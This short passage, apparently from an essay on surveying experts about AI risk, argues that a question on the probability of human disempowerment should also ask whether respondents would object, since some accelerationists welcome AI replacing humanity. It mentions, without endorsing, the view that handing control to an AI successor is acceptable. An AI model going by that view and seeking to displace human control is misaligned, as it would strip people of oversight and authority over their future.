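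One summit attendee did not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed control to a successor species that kept many of its values. Accelerationists who hope AI will replace humanity could put the probability of disempowerment at 90 percent and welcome it, but an analyst would mistake them for the most frightened respondents. The survey would therefore also need to ask whether respondents would object to that outcome.
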